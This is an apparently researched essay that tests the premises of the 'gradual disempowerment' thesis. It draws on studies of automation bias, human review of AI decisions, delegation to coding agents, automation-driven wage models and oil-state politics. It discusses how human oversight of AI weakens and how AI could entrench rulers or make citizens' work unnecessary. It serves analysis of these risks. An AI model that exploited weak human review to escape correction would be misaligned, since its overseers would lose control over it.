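These figures overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice, which probably raised the scores in the first column. The drop would be smaller if wrong advice were compared with no advice. A hospital would also soon stop using a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. Still, the experiment shows that experience protects reviewers only partly, and that a short run of good results may be enough to make them careless.

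### Teachers who corrected an AI's grades

None of this shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's five-answer exercise, a checklist that marked each answer right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one answer was right and the work deserved a 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the other half read that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own grade, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair one.

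| Error in the suggested grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the increase at 22 percent after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and region, compared with about 14 percent in the raw averages. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label had no statistically significant effect, but that estimate is very imprecise. Its confidence interval, −0.63 to 0.41 points, doesn't exclude an effect as large as the 0.30 points they found for harsh grades. They did find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient versions in a model that combined both.

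The table also shows a larger effect, which has nothing to do with AI. Teachers left an average gap of 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade, whoever had supposedly given the original grade, even though a checklist made the fair grade easy to work out. The label changed the raw average gap by at most a fifth of a point. Much of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general reluctance to depart from a number already written down.

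Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. Their evidence is weak, because teachers answered questions about the grader after choosing a grade, and on average they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. The stakes were also low, since no real pupil received these grades. Teachers might read a real pupil's work more carefully, or less carefully at the end of a pile of 30.

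### Reviewers who trust machines too little

People also reject good advice because a machine gave it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Bainbridge had earlier found a cruder version at an automated plant, where managers had to stay for the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

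Professionals show the same tendency in some settings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI model's predictions. The radiologists' performance didn't improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own judgments as independent, although both were based partly on the same image and so were likely to share some errors.

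*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is the largest attempt to find out who trusts machines too much and who trusts them too little. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in an imaginary military setting, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience of AI.

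This suggests that a little training could do harm if it moved people from suspicion to overconfidence. That seems to conflict with the Greek experiment, in which the AI label had its clearest effect on younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves good with technology. But people can be confident with computers without understanding AI, and many of those teachers may have known only enough about AI to trust it. Goulas and colleagues also warn that some of the differences between groups of teachers are uncertain.

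Simple warnings make people somewhat less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with 616 people, who classified images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. After 60 images with the AI, they classified 25 more alone, because earlier work by the same researchers had found that people keep repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. People who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its mistakes less than people who read that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped.

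The third experiment included people who had no AI. They made fewer errors than people with the AI, even those who had read the warning, so a warning label doesn't restore the judgement people would have used on their own. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the Greek experiment's three researchers, draws a similar lesson in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* and wants training that shows people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. The third experiment's task was easy enough to do well without help, so its result doesn't mean that AI makes doctors worse at hard cases.

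Aversion offers little reassurance about the second premise. A reviewer who overrides the machine too often will catch some of its errors but introduce others, and an organization that sees this happen has a good reason to remove the reviewer.

### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose an AI model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions, but also changes a share *f* of its right decisions to wrong ones.

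errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

A reviewer might correct half of a model's mistakes and spoil 5 percent of its correct decisions. If the model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 100 and adds 40, which leaves 140. If a better model makes only 20 mistakes, the same reviewer corrects 10 and adds 49, which raises the total to 59. With these figures, review reduces errors only while the model is wrong in more than about 9 percent of cases. An equally careful reviewer does more harm than good below that rate because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

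Experiments fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the ordinary variation in people's scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems, so the experiments are a fair model of human review.

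One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. With the hotel reviews, people faced the difficulty that Bainbridge described, because they had to judge a machine that was better at the job than they were.

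Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, but the general result has held up. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that updates itself as new studies come out, also finds that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

Some results were better than the average. People and AI seemed to do better together at creating things, such as text and images, than at choosing from a list of options, though Vaccaro and colleagues had few results on creation tasks and the gain over the better of the two working alone wasn't statistically significant. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same kind of evidence and found tentative evidence of better results when people learned afterwards whether each decision had been right. Explanations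 of the AI's reasoning were associated with better results if people also got this feedback and worse results if they didn't. Most experiments give no such feedback, so they may underestimate what trained reviewers can do. Many real jobs don't give it either. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice seldom finds out how good that applicant would have been.

A human reviewer may be worth having even if they add more errors than they catch. Preventing one fatal mistake may outweigh adding many small ones, and a person who signs a decision can be asked to justify it. The experiments mostly measure the number of errors, and they rarely include the very uncommon, very serious failures that people worry about most.

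### How fast new technology spreads

The case against the first premise comes from research on diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced 15 technologies across 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. The economic historian Paul David explained one such delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to approach half. To benefit fully, owners had to redesign factories that had been built around a central steam engine.

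Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. They expect this last process to take decades and think it will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators demand evidence there and failures make organizations cautious. They also expect directing and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

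Narayanan and Kapoor use a program from the health software company Epic to show how hard it is to make AI work in medicine, but the example can also be used against their argument. The program was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before that test appeared in 2021. Organizations can adopt a tool for high-stakes work quickly if it comes with software they already own.

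Their forecast also depends on the second premise. If supervising AI becomes a large part of human work, people will need to do it well to keep control. Slow adoption would give them more time to learn how, but it wouldn't ensure that they learn.

### What people delegate now

Programmers are quickly delegating more work to AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, a user has to approve each of its actions. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in over 40 percent. The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds.

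Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the agent, but had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That may be right, but the figures also fit less reassuring explanations. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it, so those who reached 750 sessions were a self-selected group. An average can also hide a split between users who watch closely and users who hardly look. Interruptions don't necessarily catch dangerous mistakes, either. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections, at 32 percent, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 percent. In another 7 percent of cases, people had all the help they needed. The company sells the agent and used a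 version of the same AI model to classify the interruptions.

Its data from other companies' agents fit the warning better. A person was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible, which is reassuring as long as people keep using agents mainly for work they can undo.

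People still direct much of the work. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The study excluded use without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most production code by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures human involvement rather than review, since someone can contribute to a change without reading all of it.

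Outside software, the evidence is patchier and suggests much less delegation. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's first study, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Use was spreading by the second study, in which data analysis and writing doubled from about 10 to 20 percent of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The fastest-growing groups of users outside software worked in management, sales and law. Across the whole economy, only about 9 percent of American firms told the US Census Bureau in mid-2025 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

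People can also adopt AI without letting it make decisions. In the Greek experiment, 48 percent of the teachers used AI at least once a week to prepare lessons, but their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. Likewise, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026) reports that American regulators have cleared more than 1,000 AI programs for radiology. Hospitals may buy these programs, but the number cleared does not show which decisions hospitals let them make.

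Software may be a poor guide to how delegation will proceed in other fields. A programmer can run a piece of code and see whether it works, but checking a legal opinion or a diagnosis can take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic accepts that this could slow delegation in such fields. It could also lead to less review, because if checking takes almost as much effort as doing the work, a busy organization will be tempted to delegate the work and skip the check.

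### Separate verdicts on speed and on review

Research supports a narrower version of the first premise. People are delegating quickly in software, where they can test and reverse most of the results. There is little evidence that they are handing over final decisions nearly as fast in medicine, law, teaching or finance. The way earlier technologies spread gives some reason to expect a delay in those fields, but it is a weak guide to how long the delay will last. Most older technologies needed new buildings or machines, while AI often arrives as an update to software that people already use. The premise would be stronger if hospitals, courts or banks let AI's decisions take effect without human approval in a growing share of serious cases. It would be narrower still if the use of AI kept rising in those fields for years while people continued to make the decisions.

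The second premise contains two claims, and the first has stronger evidence. Studies of nurses, radiologists and teachers, and experiments three decades apart, have found that reviewers miss many of a machine's errors. There is less evidence that review gets weaker as people delegate more. Most experiments last about an hour and can't show a decline over years. The findings from the Polish clinics are one sign of fading skill, and Goddard's review found that heavy workloads, time pressure and a machine that is nearly always right can all make people less careful. More delegation tends to bring all three. A reviewer with an eight-hour day can spend almost five minutes on each of 100 decisions but only 14 seconds on each of 2,000.

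However, feedback, warnings and deep knowledge of AI seem to help, so decline isn't inevitable. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that review weakens when reviewers have too many cases, too little practice and no way to learn from their mistakes. Organizations could test this by planting known errors among real cases and checking whether the same reviewers catch fewer of them each year. If the catch rate fell steadily despite practice and feedback, that would restore the broader claim. If it stayed stable, the claim would have to be narrowed further.

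The priority of this concern depends on how much other safeguards rely on human review. Psychologists and engineers have studied automation for decades, so another experiment showing that automation bias exists would add little. Tests of reviewers doing their actual jobs are much rarer. They also cost less than most safety research, and many laws and company policies are already based on the assumption that reviewers would do well in them.

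### Whether the law should require human review

Two European laws rely on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect someone, such as a refusal of credit. Under the AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems, and those overseers should be aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute object that neither law defines adequate supervision or sets out how to ensure it.

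Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He thinks the policies can do harm because they give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms and shift the blame to the clerk who approved the result. In an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right to override the algorithm may therefore also speed up delegation by making it feel safe.

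This research weakens the case for requiring a person to approve every decision. Anthropic argues against such rules for AI agents because they slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The company would profit from looser rules, but Bainbridge's argument about attention supports the same conclusion. Human approval can add errors when the machine is more accurate than the person, and it becomes a formality when cases come too fast to review properly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI's predictions properly, hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

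The case for human review is stronger when the reviewer has information the machine lacks. In the radiology experiment, information about the patient's circumstances improved the radiologists' performance, while AI predictions didn't. One of the Greek teachers asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A grading program wouldn't have that information unless somebody entered it. This supports a right to appeal to a person who can hear new facts and change the outcome, rather than a requirement that someone sign every file. Appeals also direct reviewers' attention to cases where somebody already suspects a mistake. They don't help people who never learn that a machine misjudged them, so organizations would also need to check a random sample of the other cases.

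Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm and show that people can oversee it before putting it into use. This is the most defensible way to require human review, because agencies must test whether the review works. An agency could give its reviewers cases with known errors and publish how many they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. The staff learn immediately that the image was a test, which gives them feedback that most reviewers lack and partly answers Bainbridge's objection that artificial failures would make operators distrust the machine.

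Reviewers who pass such a test will still need practice to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, and doctors could likewise read some scans without AI. This practice takes time, and a company under pressure from competitors has a reason to stop paying for it once the machine seems reliable. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

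## States and economies that no longer need people's work

AI that never made a mistake could still harm people if it did their work so cheaply that nobody had a reason to employ them. The gradual disempowerment thesis depends heavily on this possibility. Its argument about work and government has four steps.

1. AI takes over most of the work that employers now pay people to do.
2. People lose most of their income from work, and the bargaining power that came with it.
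3. Governments live on the profits of AI rather than on working people's taxes, so they lose a reason to serve their citizens.
4. Democracy, public services and welfare decay.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue for the whole chain in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think AI that replaces workers will resemble oil more than the steam engine, because it takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and they can earn money from it without relying on the public. The "curse" is that powerful organizations would then lose their incentive to invest in people.

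According to Drago and Laine, such organizations care about people partly because people bring in taxes or profits, and partly because they can threaten the organizations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government builds schools because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. A software company gives its staff free meals because a rival might otherwise hire them. Drago and Laine reject the reply that parents will always want human teachers, because even if they do, somebody has to pay for the school.

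People whose work is no longer needed could still vote out or overthrow a government. How safe they would be therefore depends largely on whether their work or their ability to threaten governments has protected them so far.

### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

Economists often study automation with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, which treats production as a collection of tasks, each performed by people or machines. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but by making production cheaper it raises demand for the tasks that still need people. New technology also creates new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, new tasks raised the demand for labour about as much as displacement reduced it, by roughly half a percent a year. Over the next thirty years, displacement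 sped up to about 0.7 percent a year, and new tasks offset about half of it.

New tasks may not protect workers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task people can. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) points out that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Someone who writes instructions for chatbots decides what result they want, types a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all these things before chatbots existed, and an AI system that can do each of them can do the new job too.

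An example based on their equations shows what happens to wages. Suppose an economy has 1 unit of labour and 9 machines, and a machine does as much as a unit of labour in any task it can do. Machines can do a share *a* of the tasks, and people do the rest. Each automated task then gets 9/*a* machines, and each human task gets 1/(1 − *a*) units of labour. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output is the harmonic mean of these amounts, so the scarcest tasks limit it.

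output = 1 / [*a*²/9 + (1 − *a*)²]

The wage is the extra output that a little more labour would produce, per unit of labour.

wage = [output × (1 − *a*)]²

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.31 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.24 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10% |

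Wages rise at first because machines are plentiful and the human tasks are the bottleneck. They peak when machines can do about 68 percent of the tasks. After that, people crowd into so few tasks that an extra worker adds little output. At 90 percent automation, each human task gets 10 units of labour and each automated task gets 10 machines. Labour is then no longer scarcer than machines, so a unit of labour earns no more than a machine.

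More machines would delay the fall in wages. With 99 machines instead of 9, the wage would be about 30 instead of 1 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

Their simulations differ widely in what happens to wages. If some tasks are always too complex for machines and automation continues at its usual pace, wages rise forever. If AI becomes able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise and then collapse before that period ends. If it takes only five years, the collapse starts in year three, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). If AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages collapse but later recover.

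This need not make people poor. The model has a single household that owns all the machines, so in the example its income rises tenfold while its wage ends up where it began. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and many own almost none, so whether automation makes people poor depends on who owns the machines and what governments redistribute. Korinek and Suh add that scarce resources such as minerals could worsen the outlook for wages. Kulveit and colleagues similarly fear that AI systems will outbid people for land and energy.

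The table also shows how people could lose influence without losing pay. The wage is the same when machines can do 50 percent of the tasks as when they can do 80 percent, but workers' share of income falls from 90 to 36 percent. A government that taxed all income at one rate would come to depend on the owners of machines for most of its revenue.

### Jobs that nobody bothers to automate

Some work may stay human even if AI could do it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. People may keep much of the rest, since Restrepo thinks most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing (Fortune, 2026). Wages settle at what it would cost to do the same work with computers, and labour's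 share of national income falls towards zero.

Average wages in this model end up higher than before AGI, which is a reason to doubt that mass poverty is inevitable. But supplementary jobs, such as tour guide or wedding singer, would give people very little leverage, because growth would hardly slow if everyone in them refused to work. The number of people in work is therefore a poor measure of whether an economy still depends on people's work.

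Societies might also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge, priest and lawmaker. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after AI could do everything. But a judge's influence comes from the authority to decide cases and has little to do with the work's market value. A few jobs with real authority might protect people's influence better than millions of supplementary ones, provided the judges decided cases themselves and didn't just sign what AI had written.

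### Employment so far

The clearest sign of displacement is among young Americans. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Some of the decline may have happened because software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, but the researchers partly ruled this out by accounting for changes that affected whole firms.

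Broader studies found little change. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Economists at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically in the most exposed occupations, though hiring of young people into them might have slowed.

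These results rule out a rapid collapse in employment up to then, but they provide little evidence about what happens later. In the small example, workers keep doing better until machines can do two thirds of the tasks. The task model therefore predicts a calm labour market in the early years of both the hopeful and the alarming scenarios. AI agents have also become much more capable since most of these data were collected, so the studies provide even less evidence about the systems that companies are adopting now.

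### From oil revenue to lasting dictatorship

No government has yet lived on the profits of AI, so people who make this argument rely on evidence from rentier states. The usual theory is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, and that citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Most of the studies compare many countries over several decades. An analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 of these studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Other minerals showed no consistent effect of this kind.

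An experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora directly tested the part about taxes. Among 1,863 villagers, the researcher prompted some to think about taxation and others to think about windfall income, and only the first group monitored public officials more. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of countries, but monitoring local officials is very different from overthrowing a dictatorship. Ross describes the cross-country evidence for the tax mechanism as "somewhat fragile", perhaps because governments hide or misreport their oil income.

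Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute that oil makes states undemocratic. Simple comparisons might miss older reasons why oil states lack democracy, such as weak institutions. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53 states that relied on natural resources had benefited politically or been unaffected.

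Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two objections. First, Haber and Menaldo had shown that many oil states became more democratic, but states without oil had moved much further towards democracy over the same period. Second, Haber and Menaldo had assumed that oil had the same effect for two centuries. No country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them.

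The effect appears after that change. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted as oil producers only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person. They also found the effect in Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model after allowing for a break around 1980.

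Smith and Waldner raise a doubt that this reply doesn't settle. They argue that any oil curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democracies, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and South-East Asian producers split between democracies and dictatorships. Smith and Waldner think the small Gulf states distort the comparison through survivorship bias, because the sample leaves out similar states that didn't last. When they corrected for this, they found no evidence of a curse, and in some regions oil may have helped new democracies survive.

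If they are right, the evidence comes from a handful of neighbouring countries with similar histories and can't support a general law about revenue and representation. Even on Andersen and Ross's account, oil mattered only when governments controlled the money. AI can't simply be compared with oil, then, because its profits go first to private companies. A government that taxed those companies might have to bargain with them, and political influence could then pass from the ruler to their owners, perhaps leaving ordinary citizens no better off.

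### Whether oil brings down democracies

A windfall could keep a dictator in power without turning a democracy into a dictatorship. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) tested for both effects with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They estimated how a country's dependence on natural resources in one year affected its chance of being a democracy the next, and let the effect differ between democracies and autocracies.

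In autocracies, the effect was large and built up over time. For a country as dependent on resources as Saudi Arabia, with a 5 percent chance of being a democracy in ten years, a lasting 10 percent increase in dependence would cut that chance to just over 2 percent. In democracies, greater dependence had no appreciable effect on whether they survived. Wiens and colleagues suggest that voters in an established democracy can already watch how a government spends its money and punish it.

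Other results on democracies are mixed. According to Ross, some studies find that oil stabilizes them, some find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies and harms poor ones. Studies within countries also show damage to democracies that survive. One study in Brazil found that a 10 percent rise in windfall transfers to towns increased corruption by 10 to 12 percentage points, helped mayors win re-election and attracted less educated candidates.

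The AI argument depends on different evidence for autocracies and democracies. For autocracies, it depends only on the claim that new revenue helps rulers stay in power, which has the stronger support. Entrenching autocracies would be serious by itself, because people who now have some hope of gaining political rights could lose it permanently. But the prediction that existing democracies will decay depends on the claim that a windfall can undermine institutions people already have, and the research on oil mostly doesn't support it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections might continue while voters' influence faded, which a study that classifies every country as either a democracy or an autocracy can't test.

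Guyana is a good recent test, because it found vast amounts of oil in 2015, when its democracy was fragile. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) examines its politics using official data, indices of democracy and 11 interviews. Guyana's democracy did get worse. A government that had lost a confidence vote delayed an election for over a year, and after losing that election in 2020 it refused for five months to leave office.

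But Swenson and Schmoll blame ethnic divisions and an electoral system that gives the winner the whole executive, both much older than the oil. Police spending has grown more slowly than the rest of the budget, which would be surprising if oil were paying for repression. Public employment rose only from 22 to 23 percent of the workforce between 2017 and 2021, whereas 80 to 90 percent of Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens work for the state. In the 2025 election, anger at a contract generous to the oil company ExxonMobil helped a new party come second, so voters could still challenge politicians over money that didn't come from their taxes.

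This is encouraging but early evidence. Guyana began producing oil only in late 2019, and the studies of autocracies suggest that the effects build up over many years. Norway and Botswana have longer records. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, as was Botswana when it found diamonds, and neither became less democratic. A Norwegian economist quoted by Drago and Laine points out that Norway also had an honest bureaucracy and an active press before it found oil. Few countries could therefore count on the same result.

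### When rulers with oil look after their people

Even a government that ignores citizens' wishes may feed and educate them. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

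*The Intelligence Curse* takes this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by the threats rulers face. A ruler who fears revolt spends on the public, and one who doesn't can keep the money. Drago and Laine reply that this spending is unstable, because the ruler can return to repression, and that surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

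The reply is plausible, but it changes the argument. Citizens in both countries contributed little to the state's income, so the loss of tax revenue can't explain why one government served its citizens so much better than the other did. The danger would then come from AI that protects rulers against revolt, and a country could acquire such AI long before AI did most of the country's work.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a book on rentier states that also fits their bleakest scenario poorly. Eibl and Hertog use it as an example of the view that oil-rich rulers will pacify people with generous welfare. The book supports relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence, more than it supports absolute disempowerment.

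### Why states built schools and widened the vote

Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) for their claim that states gave people schools and rights out of need. Tilly argued that rulers needed money and men to fight wars, so the people who had them could bargain. Parliaments gained a say over taxes this way, and states that later raised mass armies had to offer ordinary people more rights and services in return.

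Tilly also described rulers who took what they needed by force. The Russian state depended on the labour of serfs for centuries without giving them a say in government. Plantation owners in the Americas depended completely on enslaved people, who had no rights. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Wiens and colleagues similarly argue that rulers who want tax revenue have most reason to bargain with people who can move their wealth abroad or hide it.

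For their point about schools, Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Agustina Paglayan. She collected primary school enrolment rates for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America from 1828 to 2015, and compared countries that had a civil war with countries that didn't, before and after each war. In the 12 countries where civil war broke out under an undemocratic government, the war raised enrolment by an estimated 11.2 percentage points within 20 years, from an average of 20 percent.

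Paglayan argues that people in power expanded schooling because rebellion frightened them and they hoped schools would teach the next generation to obey. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. Frederick II of Prussia wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals to keep them from stealing and murdering, but not so much that they would leave for the cities to become clerks.

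Economic need explains the timing less well. England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged behind much of Europe in primary schooling, while Prussia began expanding its schools before it industrialized. Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025) reports that Paglayan, in a later book, found that internal conflict predicted schooling more consistently than industrialization, democratization or war between states did.

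Paglayan's finding therefore points to social control and doesn't support the use Kulveit and colleagues make of it. She doesn't deny that industry and foreign wars also mattered in some places. Her comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes around the time of the civil wars, and she leaves open whether the schools made anyone more obedient. But her evidence gives little reason to think that governments taught children to read mainly because they needed skilled workers.

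The argument still holds in a broader form. If AI could prevent any rebellion, rulers would no longer need schools to teach obedience. Research on voting rights also suggests that fear of rebellion led governments to extend the vote. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to do so when revolutions elsewhere had made one at home a more credible threat.

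Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that in the United States, by contrast, almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools took off. The country never developed a national curriculum, and its Civil War didn't lead to the school-building that followed civil wars elsewhere. People who already had votes may have used them to get schools. This gives some hope that democratic rights can produce public services even when rulers neither fear people nor need them.

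### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

External validity is a particular problem here because even the richest oil state needs soldiers to guard the oil fields, officials to distribute the money and workers to run basic services. AI might eventually replace all of them, in which case the record of oil states would understate the danger. Oil also runs out, which gives governments such as Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries that employ their citizens. Drago and Laine note that AI would give governments no such reason.

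The democracies that coped well with oil still depended on their citizens. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and most of the rest from people and businesses in the ordinary economy. Wiens and colleagues classed countries as highly dependent if resource income averaged at least a quarter of GDP, and all the countries in that group were autocracies. Nobody has observed an established democracy whose government could do almost entirely without its citizens' work, so the finding that democracies survive windfalls may not hold for one.

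Citizens might also get no help from abroad. In 2020 the United States, Britain, Canada and Caribbean countries all pressed Guyana's government to accept electoral defeat, and a regional court ruled against it. Oil tends to affect one country at a time, but AI could weaken citizens' position in many democracies at once, including those that would otherwise intervene.

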